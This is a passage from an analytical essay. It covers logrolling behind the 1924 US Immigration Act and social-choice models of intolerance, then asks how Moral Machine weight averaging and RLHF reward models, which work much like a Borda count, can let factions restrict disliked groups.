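The bill nearly failed while a conference committee of five members from each chamber was combining the two versions. President Calvin Coolidge asked the committee to delay Japanese exclusion until March 1925 and to let him negotiate an end to the Gentlemen's Agreement first. The committee agreed, but on 9 May the House narrowly rejected the delay and sent the text back, as the Evening Star's *JAPAN AND AMERICA* (1924) reported. Johnson had argued that the delay would let in only 80 extra Japanese immigrants under a temporary quota, while a Californian campaigner claimed that 240,000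 could come. Both sides in that dispute wanted exclusion and disagreed only about whether to delay it for negotiations.

### Whether the factions traded votes

The Senate's separate votes are the best evidence against a logroll. If the two exclusions could have passed only as a package, senators should have rejected at least one when they voted on each separately, but they accepted both. The House vote of 12 April is less informative because it covered the whole bill.

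Separate votes do not rule out a private deal. *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading* (2016) notes that legislators keep such deals secret, and that someone who trades a vote is not voting sincerely. Some of the 47 senators who chose the 1890 census might therefore have preferred the 1910 census but voted for 1890 to get support for Japanese exclusion.

The supporters of the quotas had little reason to make such deals with the Pacific coast states, which had too few votes to change the result. California, Oregon and Washington had six senators between them. Even if all six chose the 1890 census only as part of a bargain and would otherwise have voted for 1910, the 1890 census would still have won by 41 to 38. In the House, the three states had 19 members, and the bill would have passed by 304 to 90 even if all 19 had switched from yes to no. A larger western bloc might have mattered in the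 Senate, where eight switches would have reversed the choice of census.

The Pacific coast did need votes from elsewhere. On 9 May, James MacLafferty of California appealed to southern members for their votes, expecting them to sympathise because of their own racial politics. "We will not forget you if you do," he told them. He also put on record a telegram predicting that southern statesmen would help California "upon request". This is evidence that Californians offered future favours, but both chambers had already voted for exclusion, and the appeal concerned only the eight-month delay.

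Shared beliefs explain the majorities better than a trade does. In Yuill's account, politicians who rejected talk of superior races still came to agree that the country should be racially homogeneous, which to them meant European. Even defenders of southern and eastern Europeans often accepted the bar on Asians. William Edlin, who represented foreign-language newspapers, argued strongly against restricting those Europeans but told the House committee that he favoured a law to exclude the Japanese. As in the surveys that Gibson analysed, people who differed over which group to target first still agreed a good deal about the rest.

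The two targeted groups also had very different political power. Immigrants from Italy or Hungary could become citizens and vote, and several congressmen from large cities spoke up for them. Japanese immigrants could not become citizens or vote, although their American-born children were citizens. This may help explain why 32 senators opposed basing the quotas on the 1890 census but only 2 voted to keep the Gentlemen's Agreement.

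Some doubt remains about why so many senators changed their minds in April. A biographer of the secretary of state, quoted by Yuill, found it "unbelievable" that many senators really feared the supposed threat. Other historians think the letter gave senators an excuse to do what they already wanted. Lodge, supported by Reed, proposed discussing the matter in secret session, and no record of that discussion survives. Party leaders may have had the western vote in mind, since 1924 was an election year. Republicans in Seattle had warned Johnson by telegram that the issue was important to their party. An unrecorded bargain is therefore possible, but the known votes can be explained without one.

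### What bundling did achieve

Combining measures in one text probably did affect another part of the Act, the "national origins" plan. The quotas from the 1890 census were to last only three years. After that, Reed's plan would divide about 150,000 places a year according to the national origins of the white population in 1920. The conference committee put this plan back in the bill, and Sabath and Samuel Dickstein, a New York congressman, complained that the House had already defeated it on the floor. The Speaker ruled that when the Senate has replaced the whole of a House bill, the committee has "carte blanche" to write a new one on the same subject. Members could then reject the text or send it back, but they could not vote for everything except national origins. Most accepted the text. Some may have changed their minds about the plan, but others may have accepted it to get the rest of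 the Act.

Bundling also put pressure on the president. When Coolidge signed the Act on 26 May, he said he heartily approved of the rest but would have disapproved of Japanese exclusion if it had stood alone. A veto would also have blocked the Act's quotas, a few weeks before the 1921 law was due to expire. Congress might have overridden a veto anyway. The Associated Press' *ALIEN BILL AWAITS COOLIDGE'S ACTION* pointed out that the majorities in both chambers were easily large enough to do so, and the Senate votes on exclusion alone had been just as lopsided.

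The Act provided that if a court struck down any part of it, the rest would remain in force. This is weak evidence against a bargain. Factions that had each accepted something they disliked to get something they wanted might have preferred the whole Act to fall if any part did, but such clauses are common.

### Three factions and one package

In a true logroll, every faction is needed. Suppose a society of 100 people has three disliked groups, A, B and C, with 5 members each. Each group has a faction of 20 people who want to ban its meetings, and the remaining 25 people are neutral. The bans affect them as follows:

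- Members of a faction gain 5 from the ban on their own target and lose 1 from each other ban, perhaps because they dislike paying for the police.
- Neutrals lose 1 from every ban.
- Members of a target group lose 20 from the ban on their own meetings and 1 from each other ban.

Only the faction that wants A banned votes for that ban, so it fails by 20 to 80, and the bans on B and C fail in the same way. But if people must choose between all three bans and none, each faction member gains 5 from one ban and loses 2 from the others. All 60 faction members are better off with the package, so it passes by 60 to 40. A package of two bans would have had only 40 supporters and failed.

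| Choice | Votes for more bans | Votes for fewer bans |
|---|---|---|
| One ban or none | 20 | 80 |
| Two bans or one of them | 20 | 80 |
| All three bans or two of them | 20 | 80 |
| Two bans or none | 40 | 60 |
| All three bans or none | 60 | 40 |

These majority preferences form a cycle. Most people prefer two bans to three, one to two, and none to one, but most also prefer three to none. Whatever number of bans the society chooses, a majority would prefer a different number.

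The economist Peter Bernholz and the political scientist Thomas Schwartz showed in the 1970s that this circle can appear with other numbers too, whenever people's preferences are separable, meaning that whether someone wants a particular ban doesn't depend on which other bans are in force. If a majority opposes each ban on its own, the same majority would vote to remove that ban from any package. Majorities would therefore remove the bans one by one until none were left. If a majority also prefers the full package to no bans, the circle is complete.

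The outcome therefore depends on which options people compare. If the final vote is between the whole package and nothing, all three groups lose their right to meet. If anyone can propose to strike out a single ban, and people vote for what they prefer at each step, majorities will strike out all three. The factions can prevent this only by agreeing to vote together against their immediate preferences. Unless the vote is all-or-nothing, each faction has a reason to break such an agreement, because its members gain 5 if theirs is the only ban but just 3 if all three pass.

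Adding up gains and losses gives a different answer. The ban on A gives its faction 100 in total. It costs the other two factions 40, the neutrals 25, A's members 100 and the members of B and C 10:

100 − 40 − 25 − 100 − 10 = −75

The three bans therefore have a total effect of −225, even though 60 people vote for them. The package passes because a majority vote doesn't measure how badly the losers are hurt.

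A Borda count over all eight possible combinations of bans also protects the groups, as long as people rank the combinations honestly. If combinations that a person ranks equally split their points evenly, having no bans gets 460 points, any single ban gets 395, any two bans get 305 and all three get 240. Having no bans wins because the neutrals and the target groups rank it first, even though each faction member ranks several combinations above it.

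### When trading votes helps and when it hurts

Logrolling can also protect minorities. Suppose three minorities of 20 people each want an exemption from some general rule, such as a different day of rest. Each exemption brings a benefit of 10 to each member of the minority and a loss of 1 to everyone else. Separate votes fail by 20 to 80, but the three minorities can pass all the exemptions together, for a net gain of 120 from each. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock emphasised this possibility in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). An ordinary vote counts a passionate supporter and a barely interested opponent equally, but trading lets people give up votes on matters they care little about.

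Buchanan and Tullock also saw the danger. In one example, 100 farmers vote on repairing local roads at public expense. Any 51 of them can agree to repair one another's roads and make all 100 pay, so they repair the roads more than is worthwhile. William Riker and Steven Brams went further in *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (1973). Each trade of votes can benefit the two people who make it while harming bystanders. With enough trades, everyone is a bystander to most of them, and everyone can end up worse off than if nobody had traded.

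More recent work supports the pessimists. Jones (2024), in *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems*, models a committee, usually of 11 people, that votes on two issues. Two members may swap votes without knowing what the other wants. If a member cares about issue 1 by an amount *u₁* and about issue 2 by *u₂*, the expected gain from giving up a vote on issue 2 for another on issue 1 is:

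expected gain = 2|*u₁*| × *p₁* − 2|*u₂*| × *p₂*

Here *p₁* is the chance that the partner disagrees about issue 1 and the swapped vote decides it, and *p₂* is the same chance for issue 2. A swap has no effect if the partners agree or if the others outvote them. Jones found that trades usually lowered the committee's total welfare because they overrode the majority, though there were exceptions, depending on how strongly people felt about each issue. The model leaves out packages and organised factions, so it applies better to private swaps than to bills like the 1924 Act.

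In *Trading Votes for Votes* (2019), Alessandra Casella and Thomas Palfrey proved that if people can keep trading votes, a series of trades can always reach a point at which nobody can gain from another trade. This doesn't contradict the circle of majorities, because people may stop trading at an outcome that most of them would still vote to replace. When Casella and Palfrey later had participants trade votes in a laboratory, the final vote holdings moved towards the stable points that the theory predicted, but the results only weakly supported the predicted path of trades.

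These experiments show that people can find profitable trades, but not that they would trade away a minority's rights. As Jones notes, most empirical studies of vote trading are laboratory experiments with artificially assigned preferences. A participant who gives up a vote on an abstract issue loses a little money, whereas a citizen who votes to ban an unfamiliar group's meetings may feel guilty. But people who already find that group slightly objectionable may need very little in return for their vote.

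### Rules against combining measures

Most US states try to prevent legislative bargains of this kind through constitutional rules that limit each law to a single subject. New Jersey's 1844 constitution included such a rule to avoid the improper influence that could result from combining unrelated matters in one act. The federal constitution has no such rule, though the House requires amendments to be relevant ("germane") to the bill's subject.

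A single-subject rule would probably not have separated the two exclusions of 1924, since both concerned immigration. Opponents of the delay for Japan objected that a request for negotiations was not germane to the bill, but the Speaker overruled them. The three bans in the example would probably also satisfy the rule, as a law about public meetings. Courts could define subjects more narrowly, but that might also block sensible laws with many connected parts.

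Letting any legislator demand a separate vote on each target would protect minorities better. In the example, every ban would fail by 20 to 80 if people voted for what they wanted. But factions could still agree to support one another's bans, and each could check that the others had kept their word because legislators usually vote in public. Separate votes also would not have helped the Japanese in 1924, since most senators voted to exclude them anyway.

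### When a single AI objective acts as a logroll

An AI system can make decisions about every group without creating a logroll. Suppose its developer asks the 100 people about each ban separately and has the system carry out the majority's decision. Every ban fails by 20 to 80.

If the developer instead asks people to choose between two complete versions of the system, one with all three bans and one with none, the version with the bans wins 60 to 40. Customers choosing between two companies' systems may face the same problem, because they can't combine one company's policy on A with the other's policy on B. A developer could copy the better-selling system without noticing that most customers opposed each of its bans.

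Adding up how strongly people feel about each ban avoids this problem, because the total for a package is the sum of the totals for its bans. It doesn't guarantee protection, because a faction with strong enough feelings can still outweigh everyone else.

Under a Borda count, the result depends on which options people can rank. If they can rank all eight combinations of bans, the option with no bans wins. If they can rank only the full package and no bans, the count is the same as a majority vote, so the package wins. If they can also rank the bans on A and B without the ban on C, those two bans win with 120 points, against 100 for no bans and 80 for all three. Training a model on people's rankings can work much like a Borda count, so a developer may influence the result by choosing which answers to show them.

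Organised factions could also agree to approve each other's bans when they give feedback. This may be harder than in a legislature if the ratings are private, because no faction could check whether the others had kept the deal. A developer who published everyone's ratings for transparency would make such deals easier to enforce.

Asking about each ban separately works best if people's views on one ban don't depend on which others are adopted. Some people might accept a ban on a left-wing group only if a similar right-wing group were also banned, because they care about even-handedness. They can't express that condition if the developer asks about one group at a time. The developer would have to ask about both bans together to learn about it, and could then end up with a package containing bans that most people would reject if each were considered separately.

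## The Moral Machine: averaging moral weights into one score

Because the public cannot vote on every decision a machine will make, a developer can estimate from a few answers what each person cares about, combine the results, and apply them to cases nobody has voted on. In 2017, computer scientists tried this with the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars, by averaging the moral weights of 1.3 million people. Such an average can count against a group that most people mildly favour if the rest dislike it strongly enough. It can count against several such groups at once, even if different people dislike each one.

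### The survey and the proposal

The Moral Machine went online in June 2016. Visitors saw a car whose brakes had failed and chose whom it should kill, for example three elderly pedestrians or three younger passengers. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of victims and their age, sex, fitness and social status. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also tended to spare women, fit people and people of high status. Because the visitors were volunteers, they may not represent their countries.

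The survey was meant to find out what people think. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed using the answers to make decisions:

1. Describe each option by a list of numbers, called a feature vector. Theirs had 23 features, such as how many children or doctors were involved and whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians.
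2. Estimate a weight for each feature from a person's answers, so that the options he or she chose tend to score higher than the ones rejected.
3. Average everyone's weights.
4. In an emergency, score each option with the average weights and choose the one with the highest score.

The score is the dot product of the weights *θ* and the features *x*, which means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results:

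score = *θ*₁*x*₁ + *θ*₂*x*₂ + … + *θ*ₙ*x*ₙ

Suppose a car can stay on course and kill two pedestrians, or swerve and kill three passengers. One person gives each pedestrian's death a weight of −2 and each passenger's death −1. Staying scores −4 and swerving −3, so this person would swerve. Another person has the opposite weights, so staying scores −2 and swerving −6. Averaging their weights gives −1.5 for any death. Staying then scores −3 and swerving −4.5, so the car stays on course.

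Averaging the weights has the same effect as averaging the scores everyone would give each option. The method is therefore a version of the sum of intensities, except that a model estimates the intensities from people's choices. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that once the weights are averaged, the Borda count and most other common voting rules would accept the highest-scoring option. So the averaging decides whose views prevail, and choosing a different voting rule afterwards makes little difference.

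### Why a minority wins less than its share

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined averaging in a simple model with two groups, a majority and a minority. Everyone in a group has the same weights. Each set of weights can be drawn as an arrow, and the researchers gave all arrows the same length, so that only their directions differ. If the cases that arise are spread evenly in all directions, the share of cases in which two arrows favour the same option is:

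agreement = (180° − angle between the arrows) / 180°

Groups whose arrows are at right angles agree half the time, and groups with opposite arrows never agree. When the groups disagree, the minority prevails in this share of disputes:

minority's share = angle between the average and the majority / angle between the two groups

The table applies these formulas to a minority of 30%.

| Angle between the groups | Cases they dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
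|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The minority always wins less than 30% of disputes, and it wins the smallest share when it disagrees most with the majority, because opposite weights cancel out. If the majority gives a feature +1 and the minority gives it −1, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. The minority has lowered the average, but a score based on +0.4 ranks the options exactly as one based on +1 would.

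The results are worse for the minority if people answer strategically. Suppose a 70% majority cares only about feature 1, with weights (1, 0), and the minority cares only about feature 2, with weights (0, 1). Honest answers would average (0.7, 0.3). But if the majority pretends to dislike feature 2 and reports roughly (0.90, −0.43), the average becomes (0.63, 0). Feature 2 no longer counts, and the minority can't do better by changing its answers. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority wins every dispute whenever the groups reach a stable outcome, where neither can gain by changing its report. If the groups are close to opposite and similar in size, there is no stable outcome. For a minority of 30%, this happens when the angle between the two groups' weights is about 155° or more.

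They argue informally that members of a group needn't conspire, as long as each member knows the groups' sizes and the direction of the average. Visitors to a website are unlikely to know either, and they answer questions about particular accidents, which makes the weights harder to manipulate than in the model. The risk seems greater when organised groups know that their answers will steer a real system.

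### Medians, random choice and angles

One alternative is to take the median of each weight separately. This removes the incentive to exaggerate, since moving an extreme answer further out doesn't change the median. But if there are two groups and everyone within each group gives the same weights, the median is the majority's weight, so the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is honest. Another kind of median, the set of weights with the smallest total distance from everyone's, is open to manipulation in general.

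Under random dictatorship, the developer picks one person at random and uses that person's weights, ignoring everyone else's views. Nobody gains by lying, and a minority of 30% has a 30% chance of getting its way. If the developer draws only once, the majority has a 70% chance of winning every dispute from then on. A new draw for each decision would let each side win some disputes, but the machine would then treat identical cases differently. Feffer and colleagues doubt that any voting rule can reconcile conflicting values by itself, and recommend discussion among the people affected.

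In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) keep a single fixed set of weights and recommend the "angular mean", the arrow with the smallest total of squared angles to everyone's arrows. They proved that each group then agrees with at least its proportionate share of the machine's rankings over time, again if cases are spread evenly. If two groups' arrows pointed in exactly opposite directions, a 30% minority would agree with 30% of rankings instead of none. The angular mean does this by turning 54° away from the majority's arrow, towards features that neither group cares about. Those features then determine which disputes the minority wins, much as a coin toss would.

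### When scattered dislikes add up

For Feffer and colleagues, the minority is the people whose views lose, whereas in the theory of pluralistic intolerance, the minority in danger is the group that other people's views target. A rule for combining views can treat these two groups very differently.

In this invented example, a city uses average weights to decide which of two clubs gets a public hall when both want it on the same evening. Each of five factions has 20% of the people and targets a different one of five disliked groups, A to E. Each faction gives its target a weight of −1 and the other four groups +0.1. A club that belongs to none of the five groups gets 0. As in the earlier examples, the groups are too small to affect the averages.

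Asked whether A's club or an otherwise identical ordinary club should have the hall, 80% of people would slightly prefer A's. But A's average weight is:

0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0.1 = −0.12

The clubs of A, B, C, D and E therefore all lose to the ordinary club in every otherwise equal case, everywhere the city uses the system, even though a majority of 80 to 20 favours each group. A better claim can still outweigh the penalty, for instance if the club applied earlier and that counts for more than 0.12.

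To reverse the result, the other 80% would have to give A an average weight above +0.25, since 0.8 × 0.25 only just cancels the faction's −0.2. In general, if a faction makes up a share *f* of the people and gives its target a weight of −*d*, the goodwill *g* of everyone else must satisfy:

*g* > *fd* / (1 − *f*)

Scattering still helps, because it makes each faction smaller. With 20 factions of 5% each, the others' goodwill would need to exceed only about 0.05, so +0.1 would be enough. But people who tolerate a group often feel no goodwill towards it. If everyone outside the faction gives A a weight of zero, even a tiny faction makes A lose all otherwise equal cases.

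The alternatives give these results in the example:

| Rule | A's club against an otherwise equal ordinary club |
|---|---|
| Average weights | Loses every time |
| Angular mean | Loses every time |
| Median of each weight | Wins every time |
| One person drawn at random for each decision | Wins 80% of the time |
| Everyone votes for the club he or she scores higher | Wins every time, by 80 to 20 |

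Giving everyone's arrow the same length changes nothing, because the arrows in the example are already equally long. The angular mean fails because it is designed to satisfy the people whose weights it combines. If cases were spread evenly, each faction would agree with about 58% of the machine's rankings, far more than its 20% share, but that would not help A. Random dictatorship also gives the faction its share of decisions, which here means refusing A's club one time in five.

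The median protects all five targets, although it was the worst rule for the minority in Feffer and colleagues' work. It treats each weight much like a separate vote, and the majority supports A. If most people disliked A, the median would disfavor A too.

### How much the rule matters in real data

Noothigattu and colleagues compared their average with a Borda count of the individual models. The two methods chose the same option in 98.2% of tests with two options and 95.1% of tests with ten. This suggests that averaging rarely changed the result, but the test couldn't have detected the problem in the example. Their models treat people's choices as partly random, so someone who gives A a weight of +0.1 would choose A's club only 54% of the time, and someone who gives it −1 would choose it 16% of the time. In the example, A's club would therefore get only about 46% of the votes in a Borda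 count and lose, just as it does under averaging.

People's answers on the website were also fairly similar. Baharav and colleagues found an average angle of only 21° between the weights of any two of 137 Moral Machine participants. The ordinary average and the angular mean were almost identical, and even the worst-off participant agreed with about 81% of the resulting rankings. They then kept only the two features that divided participants most, which raised the average angle to 80°. Under the ordinary average, the worst-off participant then agreed with about 0.3% of rankings. The angular mean raised this to about 1.4%, twice a single participant's proportionate share.

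So averaging does little harm where people mostly agree, but may do a lot where they disagree. People probably disagree about how to treat disliked groups, though the Moral Machine is a poor source of evidence on this because it did not cover race or religion.

A single model trained on everyone's answers can have a similar bias, even if nobody averages any weights. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, trained one model on equal numbers of Moral Machine answers from 197 countries. They also trained a separate model for each country and let these models vote on 100 decisions, which they had chosen to produce disagreement. The combined model made the same choice as the most popular option in 84% of cases. Voting rules designed to give each bloc its share of decisions over time left the countries more equally satisfied.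 Such rules could also entitle a faction to some decisions against its target, unless it got its share on other matters. (Developers of language models also train on many people's pooled comparisons, in their case of answers.)

### What became of the approach

Noothigattu and colleagues described their system as a proof of concept and questioned whether sex or profession should help decide who lives. Some of them also worked on a system for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff answered questions about their preferences, some as many as 100. The system combined these preferences by Borda count instead of averaging the weights.

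The survey may have made people look more willing to discriminate than they were, because its forced choices gave them no way to say that a machine shouldn't act on their preference. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020), 87.7% of British and American participants chose to save women when they had to choose between women and men. When other participants could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did so.

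In a reply published with Bigman and Gray's paper, Awad and colleagues objected that the equal-treatment option sounded attractive partly because it did not mention killing. They had also let more than half a million visitors use sliders to show how much each factor should matter. Most of the strong preferences remained, including the one for saving the young. But although the same visitors' choices had favoured people of high status, the most common slider setting for social status was equal treatment. A system built from those choices would have penalised poor people in a way that many of those visitors rejected.

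German law has since banned much of what the averaged weights would have done. According to the Library of Congress's *Germany* (2021), an act that took effect in July 2021 requires driverless vehicles to give human life the highest priority. If harm to people is unavoidable, the vehicle's system must not weigh them by personal characteristics such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. According to *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, a guide by the law firm CMS, the act does not expressly forbid counting how many people would be hurt. The act is compatible with the original proposal, which used public preferences only where the law left the choice open.

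In the hall example, a similar law would fix the weights for all five groups at zero, however strongly the factions felt. The law might not be enough if the system also weighted a club's name or neighbourhood, because the factions' dislike could then affect the score through those features.

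## Reward models: training one AI on pooled human feedback

The method that Noothigattu and colleagues used for the Moral Machine needs a list of features to weigh. Nobody can list all the features of a good chatbot answer, so developers ask people to compare answers and train a second AI, called a reward model, to predict which ones they prefer. A reward model usually gives each answer a single score, so it has to combine the preferences of raters who disagree. In theory it does so by a rule close to the Borda count, under which a faction much smaller than a majority can sometimes get its target restricted. Several factions with different targets can all succeed.

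### From comparisons to a trained model

The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that all the leading AI laboratories use it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual steps:

1. A language model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. A rater sees two of them and picks the better one. The developer collects many such choices from many raters.
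3. The developer fits a reward model to all the choices together, without telling it who made which choice.
4. The developer trains the language model to give answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

Step 3 generally uses the Bradley–Terry formula:

chance of choosing *a* over *b* = exp(score of *a*) / [exp(score of *a*) + exp(score of *b*)]

Here exp(*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. If two answers have equal scores, the chance is 50%. A lead of 1 point raises it to 73%, and a lead of 2 points to 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

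The formula suits a single person who sometimes chooses inconsistently. If an answer wins 80% of its comparisons with another, the fitted scores are the same whether every rater prefers it 80% of the time or 80 raters in 100 always prefer it and the other 20 never do. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, say the developer is in effect training the AI for a "mythical" user, who may be unlike any real user.

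In an idealised version of step 4, the trained model's chance of giving an answer is proportional to:

starting chance × exp(*β* × score)

The number *β* sets how hard the training pushes the AI towards high scores. Halpern and colleagues point out that when *β* is large, even a small gap between two scores can greatly change how often the AI gives each answer.

### Why the scores follow a Borda count

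Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model fitted in this way ranks answers by Borda count, which they define as an answer's average chance of beating the other answers. This definition gives the same order as adding up points. The best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted share of wins match its actual share, so answers that win more often overall get higher scores. An answer can therefore rank first even if most people prefer another answer to it.

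Their example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. The reward model learns to give that information a low score, although it would help poorer students far more than it would bother the others. A Borda count tends to give extreme preferences less weight than adding up intensities would. Here that harms the poorer students, but it could also limit the influence of a faction that strongly hates another group. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

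Some developers skip the reward model and train the AI directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO also maximises the Borda count, so it has the same issue.

### How a 20% faction can win

The following arithmetic is an illustration based on the theorem, not a result from the paper. Suppose someone asks a town's AI system whether group A may hire the town hall, and 100 raters judge six possible answers. One answer gives A the usual terms. Another imposes a mild restriction, such as making A pay for extra security. The other four are evasive and of little use to anyone.

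Eighty tolerant raters rank equal treatment first and the restriction second. Twenty intolerant raters rank the restriction first and equal treatment last, because they prefer a useless answer to one that treats A equally.

| Answer | Points from 80 tolerant raters | Points from 20 intolerant raters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Mild restriction | 320 | 100 | 420 |
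| Each evasive answer, on average | 120 | 50 | 170 |

The restriction wins, although four in five raters prefer equal treatment to it. With *m* answers, each intolerant rater puts the restriction *m* − 1 places above equal treatment, while each tolerant rater puts it only one place below. If the intolerant share is *s*, the restriction wins when:

*s*(*m* − 1) > 1 − *s*, which means *s* > 1/*m*

With two answers, the faction needs more than half the raters. With four, it needs more than 25%. With six, it needs more than about 17%, so 20% is enough.

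Suppose five factions of 20% each have a different target. When the question is about B, the faction that dislikes B plays the same part and everyone else is tolerant. The system therefore restricts all five groups, even though 80% of raters prefer equal treatment for each one. Scattering still helps if the factions are small enough. Ten factions of 10% would all fail with six answers, but they would all succeed with eleven.

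In the earlier Borda count, the five bans competed with each other in one decision, and the option of leaving everyone alone won easily. An AI system answers a separate question about each group, so the factions' bans no longer compete.

The fitted scores also misrepresent how many people want the restriction. If raters divide evenly over the evasive answers, the restriction scores about 0.23 higher than equal treatment, which implies that 56% of people prefer it, when only 20% do. If the untrained model gave the two answers equally often, training with *β* = 10 would make the restriction about ten times as common as equal treatment.

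### What the threshold depends on

The result requires several assumptions:

- The developer has unlimited data, and raters compare every pair of answers equally often.
- The reward model can give any answer any score.
- Tolerant raters really do rank the restriction second, and intolerant raters really do rank equal treatment last.
- The raters have the same mix of opinions as the public.
- The developer trains on individual choices, not on the majority's choice in each comparison.

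The assumption about how raters rank the answers is the easiest to doubt. If the intolerant raters put equal treatment second, because they at least prefer it to a useless answer, the restriction needs support from more than half the raters, however many answers there are. But Siththaranjan and colleagues note that raters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, and here the intolerant raters win by pretending that equal treatment is the worst answer. Tolerant raters could respond by pretending that the restriction is the worst, which would bring the threshold back to one half.

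The outcome also depends on which answers the developer collects, even if nobody's opinion of A changes. With only one evasive answer, there are three answers in all, and a 20% faction loses because it would need more than a third of the raters. Adding three paraphrases of the evasive answer brings the total to six and makes the restriction win. Adding one paraphrase of the equal-treatment answer then reverses the result, by 450 points to 440, if raters are indifferent between the two versions.

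Near-duplicates like these are common because language models often write the same answer in slightly different words. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives an answer less weight when many others are similar to it. With this correction, the three extra paraphrases would have made no difference. But the developer still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-duplicates.

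Many developers take a majority vote among the raters of each comparison before fitting the reward model. With enough raters per comparison, the model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. Equal treatment comes first, because 80% of raters prefer it to each of the other five answers. With only three raters per comparison, a 20% faction holds the majority by chance about 10% of the time, so there must be at least ten answers, rather than six, for the faction to get its restriction.

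Other results show that the idealised theorem can be wrong in either direction. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a proof that RLHF does respect majority preferences if a single evaluator labels each comparison. Halpern and colleagues describe a less reassuring result for real reward models, which can't score every answer independently because the same learned numbers produce all the scores. In simple models of this kind, an answer that every rater prefers can score lower than its rival. So a group could, in principle, lose equal treatment that nobody opposed.

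Finally, the threshold applies to raters, not citizens. A faction that makes up 8% of the public could be 20% of a company's raters.

### What studies of pooled ratings have found

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how different ways of handling disagreement among raters change the trained model. Its 1,095 participants, from the United States and Germany, each rated five AI answers on five qualities, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The answers came from a model without safety filters, responding to prompts about gender. Raters disagreed on 85% of the answers. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

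The researchers then trained seven small and medium-sized language models by DPO to be less toxic, using five versions of the same ratings.

| How the researchers handled disagreement | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings of each answer | 0.229 |
| Took the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Took one rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Used only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

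Keeping every rating worked about 53% better than using only the majority's rating. More training data probably isn't the main reason, since averaging the ratings, which also leaves one per answer, did nearly as well. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information about safety. A majority vote discards the objections of the minority who find an answer toxic.

This is awkward for anyone who wants majority votes to protect disliked groups, because a method that counts a minority's objections to sexist answers will also count a minority's objections to letting group A hire a hall. The developer would need to distinguish raters who report harm to themselves from raters who want to restrict someone else, and a toxicity rating doesn't separate the two.

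The results also depended on who the raters were. Models trained on women's ratings were slightly less toxic than models trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings scored slightly higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives'. Another AI system, GPT-4o-mini, scored the models and agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

In a smaller study, *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians judged answers to 107 prompts about sensitive local topics. Each prompt had three answers and three judges, who could accept as many answers as they liked. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers had majority support, but a system that keeps only the most popular answer would discard the others. The answer in one of the three positions had majority support for 73 prompts but came top for only 14.

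Chua and colleagues argue that the discarded answers often reflect distinct cultural or historical viewpoints. Their main figure is weak evidence for this, because participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The study shows that people often find several answers acceptable, but its evidence for why comes from participants' written reasons.

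They also cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported the privileges of the Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous peoples) and 48% preferred equal treatment regardless of race and religion. If a single AI system trained on such opinions always gave the more popular answer, a shift of two percentage points could change what it told everyone.

None of these studies tested whether pooled feedback makes an AI restrict disliked groups. Researchers could test this directly by asking raters which groups they dislike, having them compare answers about those groups' rights, and varying the number of answers. If the illustration is right, reward models fitted to more answers should favour restrictions that most raters reject.

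### Whether the training serves people on average

Gölz and colleagues ask whether RLHF at least makes users well off on average. They measure this by distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the average benefit users could have had to the average benefit they get. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average benefit that was possible.

Some distortion is unavoidable, because a comparison shows which answer a person prefers but not by how much. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

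(*c* / 2) × (1 + exp(−*c*)) / (1 − exp(−*c*))

Here *c* measures how consistently people choose the answer that benefits them more. At *c* = 1, someone who gets the full benefit from one answer and none from the other picks the better one 73% of the time, and the lowest possible guarantee is about 1.08. At *c* = 5, that person picks it more than 99% of the time, and the lowest possible guarantee rises to about 2.5. More consistent choices make the guarantee worse because people then choose the same way whether they care a little or a lot.

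Gölz and colleagues found that RLHF can do much worse than this limit. If the AI has to stay close to its earlier behaviour, as in step 4, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with *c*, and it has no upper bound under some ways of choosing which answers to compare.

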